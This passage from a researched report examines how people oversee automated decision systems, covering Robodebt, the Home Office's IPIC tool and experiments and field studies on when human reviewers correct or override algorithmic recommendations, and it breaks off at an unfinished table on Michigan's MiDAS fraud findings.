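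That calculation leaves out the work of accepting a recommendation. The Home Office says an accepted recommendation has no effect until someone enters it into the main casework system. If that takes longer than writing an explanation, rejecting could be quicker. Explanations can also be useful because they show the people who write the rules where the rules go wrong. Kentucky's bail judges had to give a reason for overriding a recommendation too, and they still did so often, but they needed only a couple of words. How much the requirement matters at the Home Office depends on how much officials have to write and how busy they are.

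The two sides also disagree about what the tool influences. Privacy International says the training materials refer to deportations, bail conditions and applications under the EU Settlement Scheme, which lets EU citizens stay in Britain after Brexit. The Home Office says IPIC only helps to choose which case to progress, never whether to grant or refuse an application or bail, and the Information Commissioner's Office agreed. Being at the top of a list for enforcement action still matters to the person on it. Privacy International's *Complaint against the UK's automated recommendation tools in immigration operations* describes a further complaint the organisation made in August 2025 about how IPIC and a second tool process migrants' data.

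The evidence here is weaker than in the other two cases. The explanation requirement could plausibly create pressure, but neither the campaigners nor the department has shown how it affects officials' decisions.

### What carries over to current AI

All of these systems are much simpler than current AI. Robodebt's central calculation was a division by 26. The Home Office says IPIC "is not trained", meaning it applies rules that people wrote and has learned nothing from data. The Arkansas algorithm sorted people into groups using their assessment results.

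The management decisions do not depend on how the output was computed. If a large language model had set the hours in Arkansas, nurses without the power to change them would still have been unable to help a patient with too few. A better model might make fewer mistakes, for example by detecting that someone on benefits had lost a job halfway through the year, but staff still could not correct the rest.

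Errors might also be harder to prove when the system is a language model. A Robodebt recipient with payslips could show where the calculation went wrong, and someone examining the Arkansas software could find that it didn't account for diabetes. Reviewers usually can't trace a language model's answer to a faulty rule. A nurse who doubted the answer would have to argue from knowledge of the patient alone, which is less likely to persuade a manager who already trusts the system.

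### Who was held responsible?

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) examines several high-profile accidents involving automated systems and the media coverage of them. Elish argues that people may wrongly hold someone responsible who had only limited control over what the system did. The name comes from the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technology "at the expense of the nearest human operator", according to a summary by EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers.

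The Arkansas case was different because the courts ruled against the department, not the nurses, who could hardly be blamed for a decision they no longer made.

Low-level staff did not take the official blame for Robodebt either. The government cancelled the debts based on averaging and repaid the money it had collected. The Royal Commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, including Morrison and Kathryn Campbell, who had headed Human Services. The Anti-Corruption Commission found that two of the six, Withnell and Wilson, had engaged in serious corrupt conduct and that the other four had not engaged in corrupt conduct. It did not refer either of the two to prosecutors, because their key admissions are inadmissible in criminal proceedings and the remaining evidence was insufficient.

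For several years, though, the consequences fell on welfare recipients, who had even less control than an operator has. When Robodebt's own arithmetic created a mismatch, the scheme treated it as a sign that the recipient had under-reported income, and the recipient had to prove otherwise. Elish's idea fits this period fairly well if we extend it from staff to the public.

Home Office caseworkers could be blamed for IPIC's errors. In its reply to Privacy International's request, the Home Office said that "the final decision always rests with the caseworker". If IPIC recommends enforcement action against the wrong person and a caseworker accepts, the caseworker's name will be on the decision, just as doctors' names are on the UnitedHealth denials they sign. This is a prediction about who might be held responsible, because no public finding has yet blamed a Home Office caseworker for accepting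 a bad recommendation.

These cases suggest that a moral crumple zone is most likely where an institution keeps a human decision-maker but makes it hard for them to disagree. An institution that removes the person has nobody junior to blame, and responsibility is easier to trace to whoever designed the process. But three cases can't establish this, and they are not a fair sample, because courts and public inquiries look for institutional failings, whereas a manager who blames a caseworker for a single error may leave no public record.

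### Why agreement looks like accuracy

In the earlier example of 1,000 referrals, the child-protection office's caseworkers made 50 overrides, 40 of them right, and reduced errors from 100 to 70. Suppose the supervisor then requires a signature for each override, and overrides fall to five, of which four correct an error and one replaces a right answer with a wrong one. The office now makes 97 errors, but its records show that agreement with the software has risen from 95% to 99.5%. A manager who sees only the records could reasonably think the software has improved.

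Agreement is evidence of accuracy only if reviewers would have disagreed with a wrong answer. With the machine error rate *e*, catch rate *c* and false-override rate *f* defined earlier, the share of accepted outputs that are wrong is

*e*(1 − *c*) / [*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)(1 − *f*)]

Before the signature rule, 60 of the 950 accepted recommendations were wrong, or 6.3%. Afterwards, 96 of 995 were wrong, or 9.6%, almost the same as the software's own 10% error rate. If reviewers accept everything, *c* and *f* are both zero and the formula reduces to *e*, so their acceptance provides no information. The agreement rate would stay at 100% even if the software started getting 20% of referrals wrong.

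The effect can reinforce itself. A manager who takes caseworkers' high agreement with the AI system as proof of its accuracy has a reason to give them more files and less time for each, since they rarely override it. They will then override it even less, and the higher agreement rate will make the system seem more accurate.

Careful reviewers can produce the same false reassurance if they check the output against the data that produced it. Privacy International notes that Home Office records have listed thousands of people with incorrect names, photographs or immigration status. An official who compares a recommendation with one of these records may find that they match. The Home Office says it checks a random sample of its data and rules each year. This could reveal such errors only if the checkers compare the records with something independent, such as the person's original documents.

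Under Robodebt, the department treated a debt as real if the recipient didn't answer or no longer had the payslips. A count of unchallenged debts would therefore not have distinguished people who owed money from people who had moved house or could not face the paperwork.

When an institution can't find its errors in its own records, it depends on outsiders to find them. In Arkansas, disabled people and their lawyers had to go to court. In Australia, the Robodebt scheme was under heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, but the government kept raising debts based solely on averaged income until November 2019.

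## Do reviewers correct machine errors in experiments?

Recent experiments on whether people correct a machine's errors seem to contradict one another, largely because the researchers compared different things. Greek teachers corrected less of a mistake when they thought an AI had made it, Danish doctors gave an AI less weight than a simple urine test, and law students checking court files did better with an AI than without one.

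### The same wrong mark from an AI and from a colleague

In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked 1,339 Greek teachers to review a mark for a student's exercise. Each teacher saw five answers, a list showing which were right, and a suggested mark of 5 out of 10, which was always wrong. In the harsh version, four answers were right and the fair mark was 8. In the lenient version, one was right and the fair mark was 2. The researchers randomly assigned teachers to be told that the 5 came from either a colleague or an AI grading system. Each teacher then gave their own mark.

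The researchers measured how far this mark was from the fair one, so a teacher who left the 5 unchanged was 3 points off. In the harsh version, teachers were off by an average of 1.4 points when the 5 supposedly came from a colleague and 1.6 when it supposedly came from an AI. After adjusting for characteristics such as age, experience and region, the researchers estimated the difference at 0.30 points (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.50), or 22% of the remaining error when the 5 was labelled as a colleague's. The raw averages differ by about 14%, so part of the 22% comes from the adjustment.

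In the lenient version, teachers were off by about 1.9 points with the colleague's label and 1.8 with the AI's, a difference that could easily be chance. The confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.63 to 0.41, which includes an effect as large as the one in the harsh version. When both versions were analysed together, the effect of the AI label differed significantly between them, which is better evidence that the direction of the error matters.

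The suggested mark may have mattered more than the label. About half of the harsh error and more than 60% of the lenient one remained after review, whoever the teachers thought had made it, even though the list made the fair mark easy to work out. The suggested 5 may have anchored their judgement, but no group marked the same work without a suggestion, so the experiment can't show how much of the remaining error the 5 caused. Some teachers may think that a student with one right answer deserves more than 2.

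Megalokonomou explained teachers' greater deference to a harsh AI in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*: "When it's being strict, people read that as competence." In the researchers' statistical analysis, teachers' ratings of the grader's ability accounted for 73% of the label's effect and ratings of its responsibility for 47%, with some overlap between the two. But the teachers gave these ratings after choosing their marks, so some may have been justifying what they had just done. They also rated the AI as less able than a colleague on average, even in the harsh version, where the difference was smaller. That should have made them less willing to accept its mark, so the explanation is much less certain than the finding that they deferred more to a harsh AI.

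The effect of the label was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree, taught humanities or felt confident with technology, and it was close to zero for their counterparts. Monash Business School presents this as a warning about early adopters, but Goulas and colleagues advise caution because the confidence intervals for some of these groups overlap. This evidence does not justify choosing a school's reviewers by age.

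Doctors in Denmark reacted to an AI label in the opposite way. Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026), in *AI adoption by human experts*, gave 372 primary care doctors descriptions of patients who might have a urinary tract infection. The doctors made a diagnosis and a treatment decision. Some then received an AI's prediction, and others received the result of an equally accurate dipstick test (a strip dipped in urine), before they all decided again. Doctors changed their beliefs 41% less in response to the AI, and roughly a third largely ignored it.

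The doctors who ignored the AI worked at clinics that used less technology, but they practised and prescribed much like the other doctors.

The contrast with Greece is probably due in part to what the AI was compared with. Doctors have routinely used dipsticks for years, whereas a colleague who gives 5 out of 10 to work that deserves 8 has just made an obvious mistake. People could reasonably trust an unfamiliar AI more than that colleague and less than the dipstick. The tasks also differed, and no study has given the same people advice from all three.

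### Advice that fits what people already believe

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc looked for automation bias in public-sector decisions and didn't find it. They gave participants a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. Participants were no more likely to follow the prediction when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human expert.

A second experiment also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, a pattern called selective adherence. They did this whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a human expert, so the algorithm did not create the bias, but its reputation for neutrality did not prevent it either.

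When they repeated the design with Dutch civil servants, they again found no automation bias, and this time no selective adherence either. The Netherlands had recently had a scandal over childcare benefits, in which the authorities relied on an algorithm with discriminatory results. The researchers suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but officials might differ from the public in other ways, or the earlier result might not be reliable.

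These experiments define automation bias as deferring more to a machine than to a human expert. A reviewer who defers far too much to both would show no bias by this measure, but would still miss errors if an office replaced its experts with software.

A larger study tested whether professionals would correct a system that discriminates. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* is by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, mainly at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. The researchers first had 528 people in Germany and Italy add up numbers for five minutes and decide how much of a loan to repay. They then trained models to use characteristics such as age, education and an interview score to predict who would do well. A "generic" model also used gender and nationality, and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent,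 Germans. A "fair" model left both out.

Next, 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. About a third had no AI, a third saw grades from the fair model and a third saw grades from the generic one. The researchers told those with AI which model they had, and warned those with the generic model that relying on it could lead them to discriminate. The professionals' pay depended on how well an applicant they had chosen had performed.

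Participants were influenced equally by the two models but didn't follow either very often. When one applicant's overall grade was two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most participants would have earned significantly more by always following the grades, and those who had an AI earned no more than those who didn't. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the result as algorithm aversion, not automation bias.

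The centre's own summaries emphasise different findings. EU Policy Lab (2024) reported that overseers had largely ignored the AI's advice. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) reported that they were as likely to follow a system designed to be fair as one that was not. Both are accurate, but someone who read only the later summary could easily think that the overseers had blindly followed a biased machine.

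The generic model still changed who got jobs and loans. Without an AI, the professionals favoured women over men. The fair model removed this preference, and the generic model reversed it. The generic model also led them to discriminate against Italians, while the fair model did not remove bias by nationality.

A small influence can have this effect if it is always in the same direction. Suppose professionals choose between a man and a woman 1,000 times, and pick the woman 520 times when they decide alone. If a system's grades make them 5 percentage points more likely to pick the man, they will pick the woman only 470 times, and the group will have gone from favouring women to favouring men. About 95% of the decisions would still be the same as before, and each professional could truthfully say that they rarely followed the system.

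Professionals who had said they preferred men chose men more often, and this tendency was about equally strong with the fair model, the generic model and no AI. According to the paper's conclusion, people followed the generic model more often when they shared its preferences. This looks like selective adherence, but they may simply have agreed with the model. Someone who prefers men will often choose the man whom the model grades higher, even without looking at the grade.

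This experiment could not show whether the professionals would catch a particular error, because they never saw how many sums an applicant had solved and so could not check any individual grade. They could only decide how much to trust the grades in general, and the warning about discrimination did not make them trust the generic model less than the fair one. Warnings can affect what people report noticing. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 93% of those who had received a warning said they had detected errors, against 82% of the others, but this does not show that they corrected them.

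### Why radiologists gained nothing from an accurate AI

The professionals in the hiring and lending study could have done better by following the advice more often, but that would not have been enough for the radiologists in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026).

The researchers recruited 227 radiologists to assess chest X-rays from past patients. For each X-ray, the radiologists saw an AI's estimate of the probability that a condition was present, the patient's clinical history, both, or neither. The researchers measured accuracy against the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists, because most of the conditions have no definitive test.

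The AI beat 78% of the radiologists on a standard measure of how well someone separates patients with a condition from those without it. When the radiologists could see its predictions, their estimates moved 18% closer to the AI's but became no more accurate on average. Clinical history, which the AI did not have, brought their estimates 4% closer to the specialists' opinion.

Gains in some cases and losses in others cancelled out in the average. Seeing the AI's prediction helped when the AI gave a condition a very low probability, and did harm when it gave a mid-range one. It also helped radiologists who would otherwise have been unsure, but harmed those who would have been confident, and usually right, that a condition was absent.

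<br>

That their confidence was mostly correct is an inference from this harm, not a figure that Agarwal and colleagues report.

The harm is puzzling, because someone who weighs evidence correctly should not do worse on average when they get more of it. To find out what went wrong, the researchers fitted a model of how people update their beliefs. It uses odds, so a 20% probability is odds of 1 to 4:

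log(odds after advice) = *d* × log(own odds) + *b* × log(strength of the AI's evidence)

The strength of the evidence is how many times more likely the AI's prediction would be if the condition were present than if it were absent. Someone who combines the two correctly has both *b* and *d* equal to 1. The researchers call a *b* above 1 automation bias and a *b* below 1 *automation neglect*. They found that *d* was close to 1 and that the radiologists showed automation neglect.

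Suppose a radiologist puts the probability of a condition at 20%, and the AI's prediction is six times as likely if the condition is present as if it is absent. The odds should rise from 1:4 to 6:4, which is a probability of 60%. If *b* is 0.5, the radiologist multiplies the odds by only about 2.4 (the square root of 6) and arrives at 38%.

Automation neglect alone cannot explain the harm. A radiologist whose only error is giving the AI's advice too little weight still adjusts their assessment in the right direction, just not far enough. Any advice that changes this radiologist's decision would also have changed the decision of someone who weighed it correctly.

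The second mistake was double counting. The radiologist and the AI look at the same X-ray, so an AI that reacts to a shadow the radiologist has already considered adds little information. In the example, the AI's prediction alone might be six times as likely for a patient with the condition as for one without it, but only 1.5 times as likely once we account for what the radiologist already saw. The right answer would then be 27%, so the radiologist who arrived at 38% overreacted, despite giving the AI half the weight it seemed to deserve.

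Telling staff to trust the AI more could make the problem worse. If the radiologist in the example gave the AI full weight but kept double counting, the estimate would rise to 60%, even further from 27%.

Huang and colleagues found that the Danish doctors also double-counted evidence when shown both the AI's prediction and a redundant signal. The doctors treated positive and negative results as equally informative, although they weren't. For example, if a test is positive for 90% of infected patients and 40% of healthy ones, a positive result multiplies the odds of infection by 2.25, while a negative result divides them by 6. Mistakes in handling the evidence led the Danish doctors to prescribe more antibiotics when they had the AI's signal.

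Agarwal and colleagues conclude that most cases should go either to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone, unless radiologists can learn to combine the AI's assessment with their own correctly. Their image-reading algorithm dates from 2019, so the best way to divide the cases might be different with a current system. But a better algorithm would not by itself stop radiologists from counting the same evidence twice, once in their own reading of the image and again in the AI's.

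### When an AI made review faster and more accurate

Checking is easier when a reviewer can compare the AI's answer with a document. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) tested this on debt cases from Los Angeles. A default judgment is a ruling for the party that sued, made because the other side never responded, as happens in most of these cases. Court staff must check that the company claiming the debt has met the legal requirements, such as suing within four years and proving that it owns the debt.

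The researchers built an assistant from a large language model. For each requirement, it recommended "satisfied" or "not satisfied" and quoted the relevant passage from the case file, which the reviewer could open and read. After 80 minutes of training, 66 law students each reviewed 12 cases, some with the assistant and some without. They had up to ten minutes per case.

Students with the assistant were right about 5.3 percentage points more often, a relative improvement of 6%, and spent 26% less time on each requirement. They made 62% fewer errors when checking the amount of the debt, a task that required searching many pages for a figure. The improvement was very small for checking whether the request matched the original complaint.

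Averaged over the seven requirements, students working alone were right about 88% of the time, the assistant alone 93%, and students with the assistant 94%. The assistant would therefore have achieved almost all of the improvement over unaided students without any human review. The difference of about one point between the assistant alone and students with the assistant was not statistically significant.

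Worledge and colleagues report that students caught most of the assistant's mistakes but sometimes accepted a wrong recommendation on a requirement that an unaided student had judged correctly. If they caught more than half of the mistakes and the overall error rate fell by only about one percentage point, they must also have changed roughly 3% of the assistant's correct answers to wrong ones.

Few of the cases had serious defects, so the evidence that the assistant helped students find them is limited. In reviews of cases that the court should have rejected outright, students rejected 8 of 11 (73%) without the assistant and 9 of 11 (82%) with it. In reviews where the amount should have been lower, they caught the error in 11 of 18 (61%) without the assistant and 17 of 18 (94%) with it.

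In a random sample of 92 requests for default judgment, the researchers found six that the court should have rejected, and it had granted all six. Court staff have about four minutes per case, while the students had up to ten, were given a checklist and knew they were being tested. Six cases is a very small number, and the unaided students also wrongly rejected 18% of the sound requests. Still, the difference between the court and the unaided students was much larger than the difference the assistant made. A court that bought the assistant and then cut the time per case might lose more than it gained.

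### How the comparison changes the answer

Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 experiments in a 2024 meta-analysis, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. On average, people working with an AI did better than people alone, but worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. Working together tended to reduce accuracy when the AI was better alone and to increase it when the person was. The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, before today's models, so the average may not hold for current systems. In Berger and colleagues' more recent analysis, under-reliance was a bigger problem than over-reliance.

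The radiologists fit the older pattern, since most of them would have done better by copying the AI. The law students fit it less well, because when using the assistant they at least matched its accuracy, which was higher than theirs on their own. One likely reason is that the assistant pointed them to the evidence, so they could often recognise a wrong answer without finding the right one from scratch.

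The same performance can look good or bad depending on what it is compared with. Suppose reviewers get 80 of 100 cases right alone, 86 with advice from an AI system that gets 90 right by itself, and 88 with advice from a colleague who also gets 90 right. A researcher could correctly report that the AI prevents six errors (86 against 80), that human review adds four errors (86 against 90), or that people make worse use of a machine's advice than a person's (86 against 88).

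The experiments also differ in what reviewers could check:

| Study | What reviewers could check the advice against | Comparison | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goulas and colleagues | A list of right and wrong answers | The same mark from a colleague | More deference to the AI's harsh marks |
| Huang and colleagues | Their own first diagnosis | An equally accurate dipstick test | Less weight on the AI |
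| Gaudeul and colleagues | Nothing that would settle a particular case | No AI, or a fairer AI | Little adherence, but biased outcomes |
| Agarwal and colleagues | The X-ray and sometimes the clinical history | No AI, and the AI alone | No average gain |
| Worledge and colleagues | Quoted passages from the case file | No AI, and the AI alone | Faster and more accurate than unaided review |

Visible evidence helps, but it isn't enough. The Greek teachers had the clearest evidence of anyone and still left much of the error uncorrected. The law students had to open a file to check a quotation, yet they caught most of the mistakes. The teachers may have cared less, since their only reward was a €0.50 donation to charity. Or they may have seen a mark as partly a matter of opinion, since a mark between 5 and 8 leaves more room for compromise than a date of last payment.

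Only the Greek experiment randomised the direction of the error, so it is the best evidence that direction matters. However, we can't infer from it which direction would be worse elsewhere. In the child-protection office, for example, a wrong score of 3 is lenient towards the parents but harsh towards the child, and nobody has tested which of these a caseworker would respond to.

Reviewers' prior beliefs also affect the results. A third of the Danish doctors saw little value in the AI whatever it predicted, and the hiring professionals' preferences for men or women influenced their choices whether or not they used a system. If a third of reviewers ignore a system and the rest follow it too closely, their average level of trust could look sensible even though it describes none of them.

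### What the experiments leave out

The Greek teachers each saw only one mark, which was wrong. A real reviewer might see hundreds of correct outputs before an error. The law students reviewed 12 cases in one sitting, too few for them to become complacent or bored. Experiments this short probably overstate how carefully people would check after six months in the job.

Most participants also had no manager overseeing their work. No head teacher had chosen the grading system, and no hospital manager was counting how many X-rays the radiologists read in an hour. They could override the AI without asking anyone to sign off, explaining themselves or missing a target.

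This omission matters most for the findings of algorithm aversion. The hiring and lending professionals largely ignored the AI when doing so cost them only a little money. Gaudeul and colleagues later interviewed 13 of them, who saw themselves as representing their employer and showed no willingness to challenge its guidelines. They also put the company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. Thirteen volunteers can't represent all 1,411 participants, but their answers suggest the same professionals might follow a system much more closely if their employer told them to.

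They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override an AI, and feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well. Individual reviewers can't easily supply either for themselves.

Some participants in Kremer's experiment set other people's bonuses, and a specialist in Almog's evaluated freelancers. Both experiments come closer to a real workplace, but neither tested whether reviewers catch more or fewer planted errors after a manager has endorsed the system. A researcher could test this by adding a head teacher to the Greek design. Some teachers would learn that the head had approved the AI and wanted a written reason for every changed mark, while others would see the same marks without that message. Each teacher would also say privately what mark the work deserved. If the private marks were right but the official ones stayed at 5, the teachers would have spotted the error and left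 it in place because of the head.

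## Do human overrides improve decisions in courts, agencies and firms?

Records of real decisions reflect the deadlines, supervisors and consequences that experiments leave out, but they rarely show what would have happened if someone had decided differently. Studies that use various methods to work around this gap suggest that overrides help when staff have relevant information that the software lacks, and that many people override good algorithms without it.

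### A fault in Allegheny County's risk scores

In August 2016, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania introduced software to help staff on its child-protection hotline decide which reports to investigate. The software gives each report a score from 1 to 20, based on the family's past contact with welfare, the courts and other public services. Staff also hear the caller's allegation and can look up the family's records themselves. If the software rates any child's risk of removal from home at 18 or more, staff must investigate unless a supervisor agrees to drop the report.

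After the launch, a fault made the software read some of the records as zero and display some wrong scores. The county later found and disclosed the fault. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) compared the displayed scores with the correct ones. If staff had just followed the software, they would have investigated families with the same displayed score equally often, whatever their correct scores were.

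Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, staff investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher and around 30% of the rest. The investigations supported their choices, as the county went on to provide services to more than half of the investigated families in this range whose displayed score was too low, and to only 15% of the others.

Staff found it harder to resist scores that were too high. The software flagged some reports as needing a supervisor's approval to drop. Staff investigated 66% of these reports overall, and 57% of those flagged by mistake. They dropped the other 43% of the mistakenly flagged reports even though each one required approval, which is more than we might expect from the earlier evidence about the burden of overriding.

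*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2022), a later analysis by the same researchers, adjusted for the type of allegation, the time of year and the staff member who took the call. It found a slight tendency towards automation bias where dropping a report required approval. A wrong flag was associated with about twice the odds of an investigation, but this estimate was not statistically significant by the researchers' standard. The data can't show whether staff believed the flag or wanted to avoid asking a supervisor for approval.

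The correct score is still only a prediction, and nobody visited the families whose reports staff dropped. The researchers therefore judged decisions about all families against the correct score, and judged them against the need for services only when staff had investigated the family. We therefore learn little about children in danger whom both the staff and the correct score missed.

The fault also produced errors that were unusually easy to catch, because staff could still see the information the software had lost and had learned to use it before the software arrived. De-Arteaga and colleagues wondered whether people who started the job later would do as well.

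### A randomised trial with hospital records

A randomised trial in another American child-protection agency provides stronger evidence for discretion. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) studied 4,681 reports and randomly chose which ones would show a risk score to teams of social workers. The teams could ignore the score, but they consulted it in at least 73% of the decisions where it was available. The researchers linked the reports to statewide hospital records so that they could see what happened to children whether or not anyone had visited them.

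Children had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries when the teams could see the score. The teams investigated about 30% of reports either way, and did not investigate more of the highest-scoring children. They seem to have become better at choosing which children to visit. Their notes suggest that the score drew their attention to information it did not include, such as a recent change in a family's circumstances.

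The teams in the trial chose not to investigate some children with the maximum score of 20. When the teams couldn't see the score, these children later suffered more harm than average, by almost 0.6 standard deviations on an index built from the hospital records, compared with only 0.1 when the teams could see it. The difference could be chance (*p* = 0.07), but it suggests that the teams were usually right when they knowingly dropped a report with a score of 20. A rule requiring them to investigate every such report would probably have prevented little further harm.

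The law did not allow the researchers to test the software alone, so they estimated how it would have done if the agency had investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores. They assumed that skipping a visit would not have harmed the children whom only the social workers would have investigated, which favours the software. They then tried a range of possible benefits from visiting the children whom only the software would have selected. With realistic benefits, the teams with access to the score still did slightly better than the software alone, although this difference could also be due to chance.

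The agency had deliberately limited the software to the family's history, so workers knew they had to assess the current allegation themselves. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) analysed transcripts of caseworkers' discussions in a similar setting (*How Do Human Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine Generated Risk Scores*). The caseworkers disregarded mid-range scores but paid attention to very high and very low ones. When they disagreed with a score, they often said the algorithm overemphasised the past. That can be a good reason to override a score, because a worker can say what has changed.

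### Why most bail judges did worse than an algorithm

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) provides the best-known evidence against discretion. It examines 37,855 cases that 62 bail judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic US city between 2016 and 2020. An algorithm recommended releasing or detaining each defendant before trial. By law, the judges could consider only the risk that a defendant would miss a court date or be arrested again ("misconduct" in the paper).

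A judge might override the algorithm just to release more people, without disagreeing about who is most dangerous. To separate leniency from skill at predicting misconduct, the researchers compared each judge with an algorithm that released the same share of defendants, starting with the lowest risk scores. If the people the judge released had a higher rate of misconduct than those the algorithm released, the judge was worse at predicting it.

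It is hard to compare a judge's decisions with an algorithm's because the algorithm would have released some people whom the judge jailed. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants and 12 of them commit misconduct. The algorithm would also have released 80, including 70 of the people the judge released. Of those 70, 9 commit misconduct. The other 10 are in jail, so we can't observe how many would have committed misconduct if released. The algorithm's total could be anywhere from 9 to 19, and we can't tell whether it beats the judge's 12.

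The researchers estimated the missing number using the court's rota, which assigned judges to defendants almost at random. Differences in the judges' results therefore came mainly from their own decisions. If a judge released nearly everyone, the misconduct rate among that judge's defendants would be close to the rate for the whole group. Where no judge was that lenient, the researchers fitted a line through the judges' release and misconduct rates and extended it to a release rate of 100%. They then repeated this for defendants below each of several risk scores.

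The conclusion depends heavily on this extrapolation. If we assume nothing about the people in jail, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0% to 98%. With the extrapolation, the estimate is 90%. A more cautious version, which extrapolates only as far as the most lenient judge, gives at least 87%.

On average, misconduct was 2.4 percentage points (15%) higher under the judges than it would have been under the algorithm at the same release rate. An estimated 69% of the judges would have done better by choosing whom to release at random, although this figure has a wide margin of error. About 15.9% of the people the judges released committed misconduct, compared with an estimated 14.7% if they had released everyone. Since the judges released 83% of defendants, these figures imply that only about 9% of the people they jailed would have committed misconduct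 if released. This estimate is also very uncertain, but it suggests that the judges jailed many of the wrong people.

The 10% of judges who beat the algorithm overrode it about as often as the others, and in similar cases. They also had similar experience and political affiliations, but were less likely to have worked in law enforcement. Both groups seemed to use the information in the algorithm in much the same way, but they used other information differently. In a survey, the judges who beat the algorithm gave more weight to defendants' mental health, substance abuse and finances, while the others gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The other judges also jailed more low-risk defendants after handling the case of another defendant who had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release.

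These judges had less chance to add useful knowledge than the social workers in Grimon and Mills's trial. They generally decided from a written report before a hearing that lasted less than five minutes. Some may also have cared about things the law told them to ignore, which would make them look worse at prediction than they were. But the result hardly changed when the researchers weighted each type of misconduct by its cost to society, so special concern about serious crime is unlikely to explain it.

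Anwar, Engberg and colleagues (2024), in *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment*, also found that many overrides achieved little. Judges who usually followed release recommendations released more than three times as many defendants as judges who rarely did, but reoffending did not differ between the two groups' defendants. The stricter judges evidently jailed many people without making the public safer.

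### Managers and experts in firms

Outcomes are missing in hiring too, because nobody knows how a rejected applicant would have done in the job. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied 15 firms that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. Managers learned whether each applicant scored in the top, middle or bottom group, but could still hire whom they liked. The study counted an exception when a manager hired someone from a lower group while an applicant from a higher group was available.

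NBER's *Testing versus Manager Discretion in Hiring* found that introducing a job test increased the average length of stay by about 15%. Among managers with similar applicants, those who made more exceptions to the test's recommendations hired people who left sooner. If the exceptions had reflected real insight, those people should have stayed longer. A manager might reasonably accept a shorter stay from a more productive worker, but the researchers checked output per hour where firms recorded it and concluded that this was unlikely to explain the result. The comparison is between managers, so it doesn't show that every exception was a mistake.

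Hotel managers did poorly for a different reason, according to *Strategic Responses to Algorithmic Recommendations* (Garcia, Tolvanen and Wagner, 2023). They could have had very precise information about the right room price, but they seldom spent the time to use it. Using data from nine hotels, the paper estimates that the managers' decisions reduced the money lost to wrong prices by only 1–2% compared with never changing a price. Letting the software set prices would have reduced these losses by an estimated 4–36%. About 80% of the gain from automation would have come from changing prices more often. These figures come from an economic model of the managers' behaviour, since no hotel handed over control.

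In Peru's environmental enforcement agency, managers were better than an algorithm at assigning cases. Ferreira and Cermeño León randomly gave analysts lists of cases chosen by either their managers or an algorithm (*Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity*, 2026). The share of cases finished on time was 5 percentage points lower with the algorithm. Managers had used their discretion to match cases to analysts, and probably knew things about their staff that were not in the data. In a field experiment, loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when encouraged to question an AI's recommendations, according to ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026).

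Experience helps people spot bad advice, but it can also make them reject good advice. Allen and Choudhury, in *Algorithm-Augmented Work and Domain Experience*, compared how well IT support staff solved technical problems with and without a tool that suggested solutions. Only people with moderate experience did significantly better with the tool. Novices often couldn't judge its suggestions. The most experienced staff could, but they still rejected many correct ones, partly because they felt more accountable for any unintended consequences. An organisation that lets only its most experienced staff override the software may still get many mistaken overrides.

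### Kentucky judges returned to old habits

The effect of a recommendation can also fade. Albright found that Kentucky's 2011 law made bail judges more lenient, but the law professor Megan Stevenson followed the change for longer in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, using data on more than one million criminal cases. The law significantly changed how judges set bail but only slightly increased the number of people released, and both effects shrank as judges returned to their previous habits. The Intercept (2020) reported that releases without bail initially rose by 13 percentage points, but that more than half of this increase had disappeared by the start of 2016.

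Stevenson compared total releases and total misconduct before and after the policy change, so the study did not require guessing what each jailed defendant would have done if released. The weakness of this method is that other things may have changed over the same years.

The data show that judges drifted away from the recommendations, but not that their later decisions were worse. Missed court dates and crime before trial increased along with releases, so some judges may have become stricter because they had seen these harms. Others may have stopped paying attention to the tool. When an organisation introduces similar software, how closely staff follow it in the first few months is a poor guide to how closely they will follow it after several years.

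### Michigan's fraud findings, with and without staff

Michigan's unemployment agency provides a rare comparison between decisions by software alone and decisions that also involved staff. Between October 2013 and August 2015, its MiDAS software searched for fraudulent benefit claims. The state reviewed the cases after widespread complaints, and Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported an early finding that 93% of the fraud decisions in a first group were wrong.

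The completed review covered 62,784 cases in which the agency had imposed a fraud penalty and the person had not appealed. Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives these results:

| How the agency made the original finding | Cases reviewed | Findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
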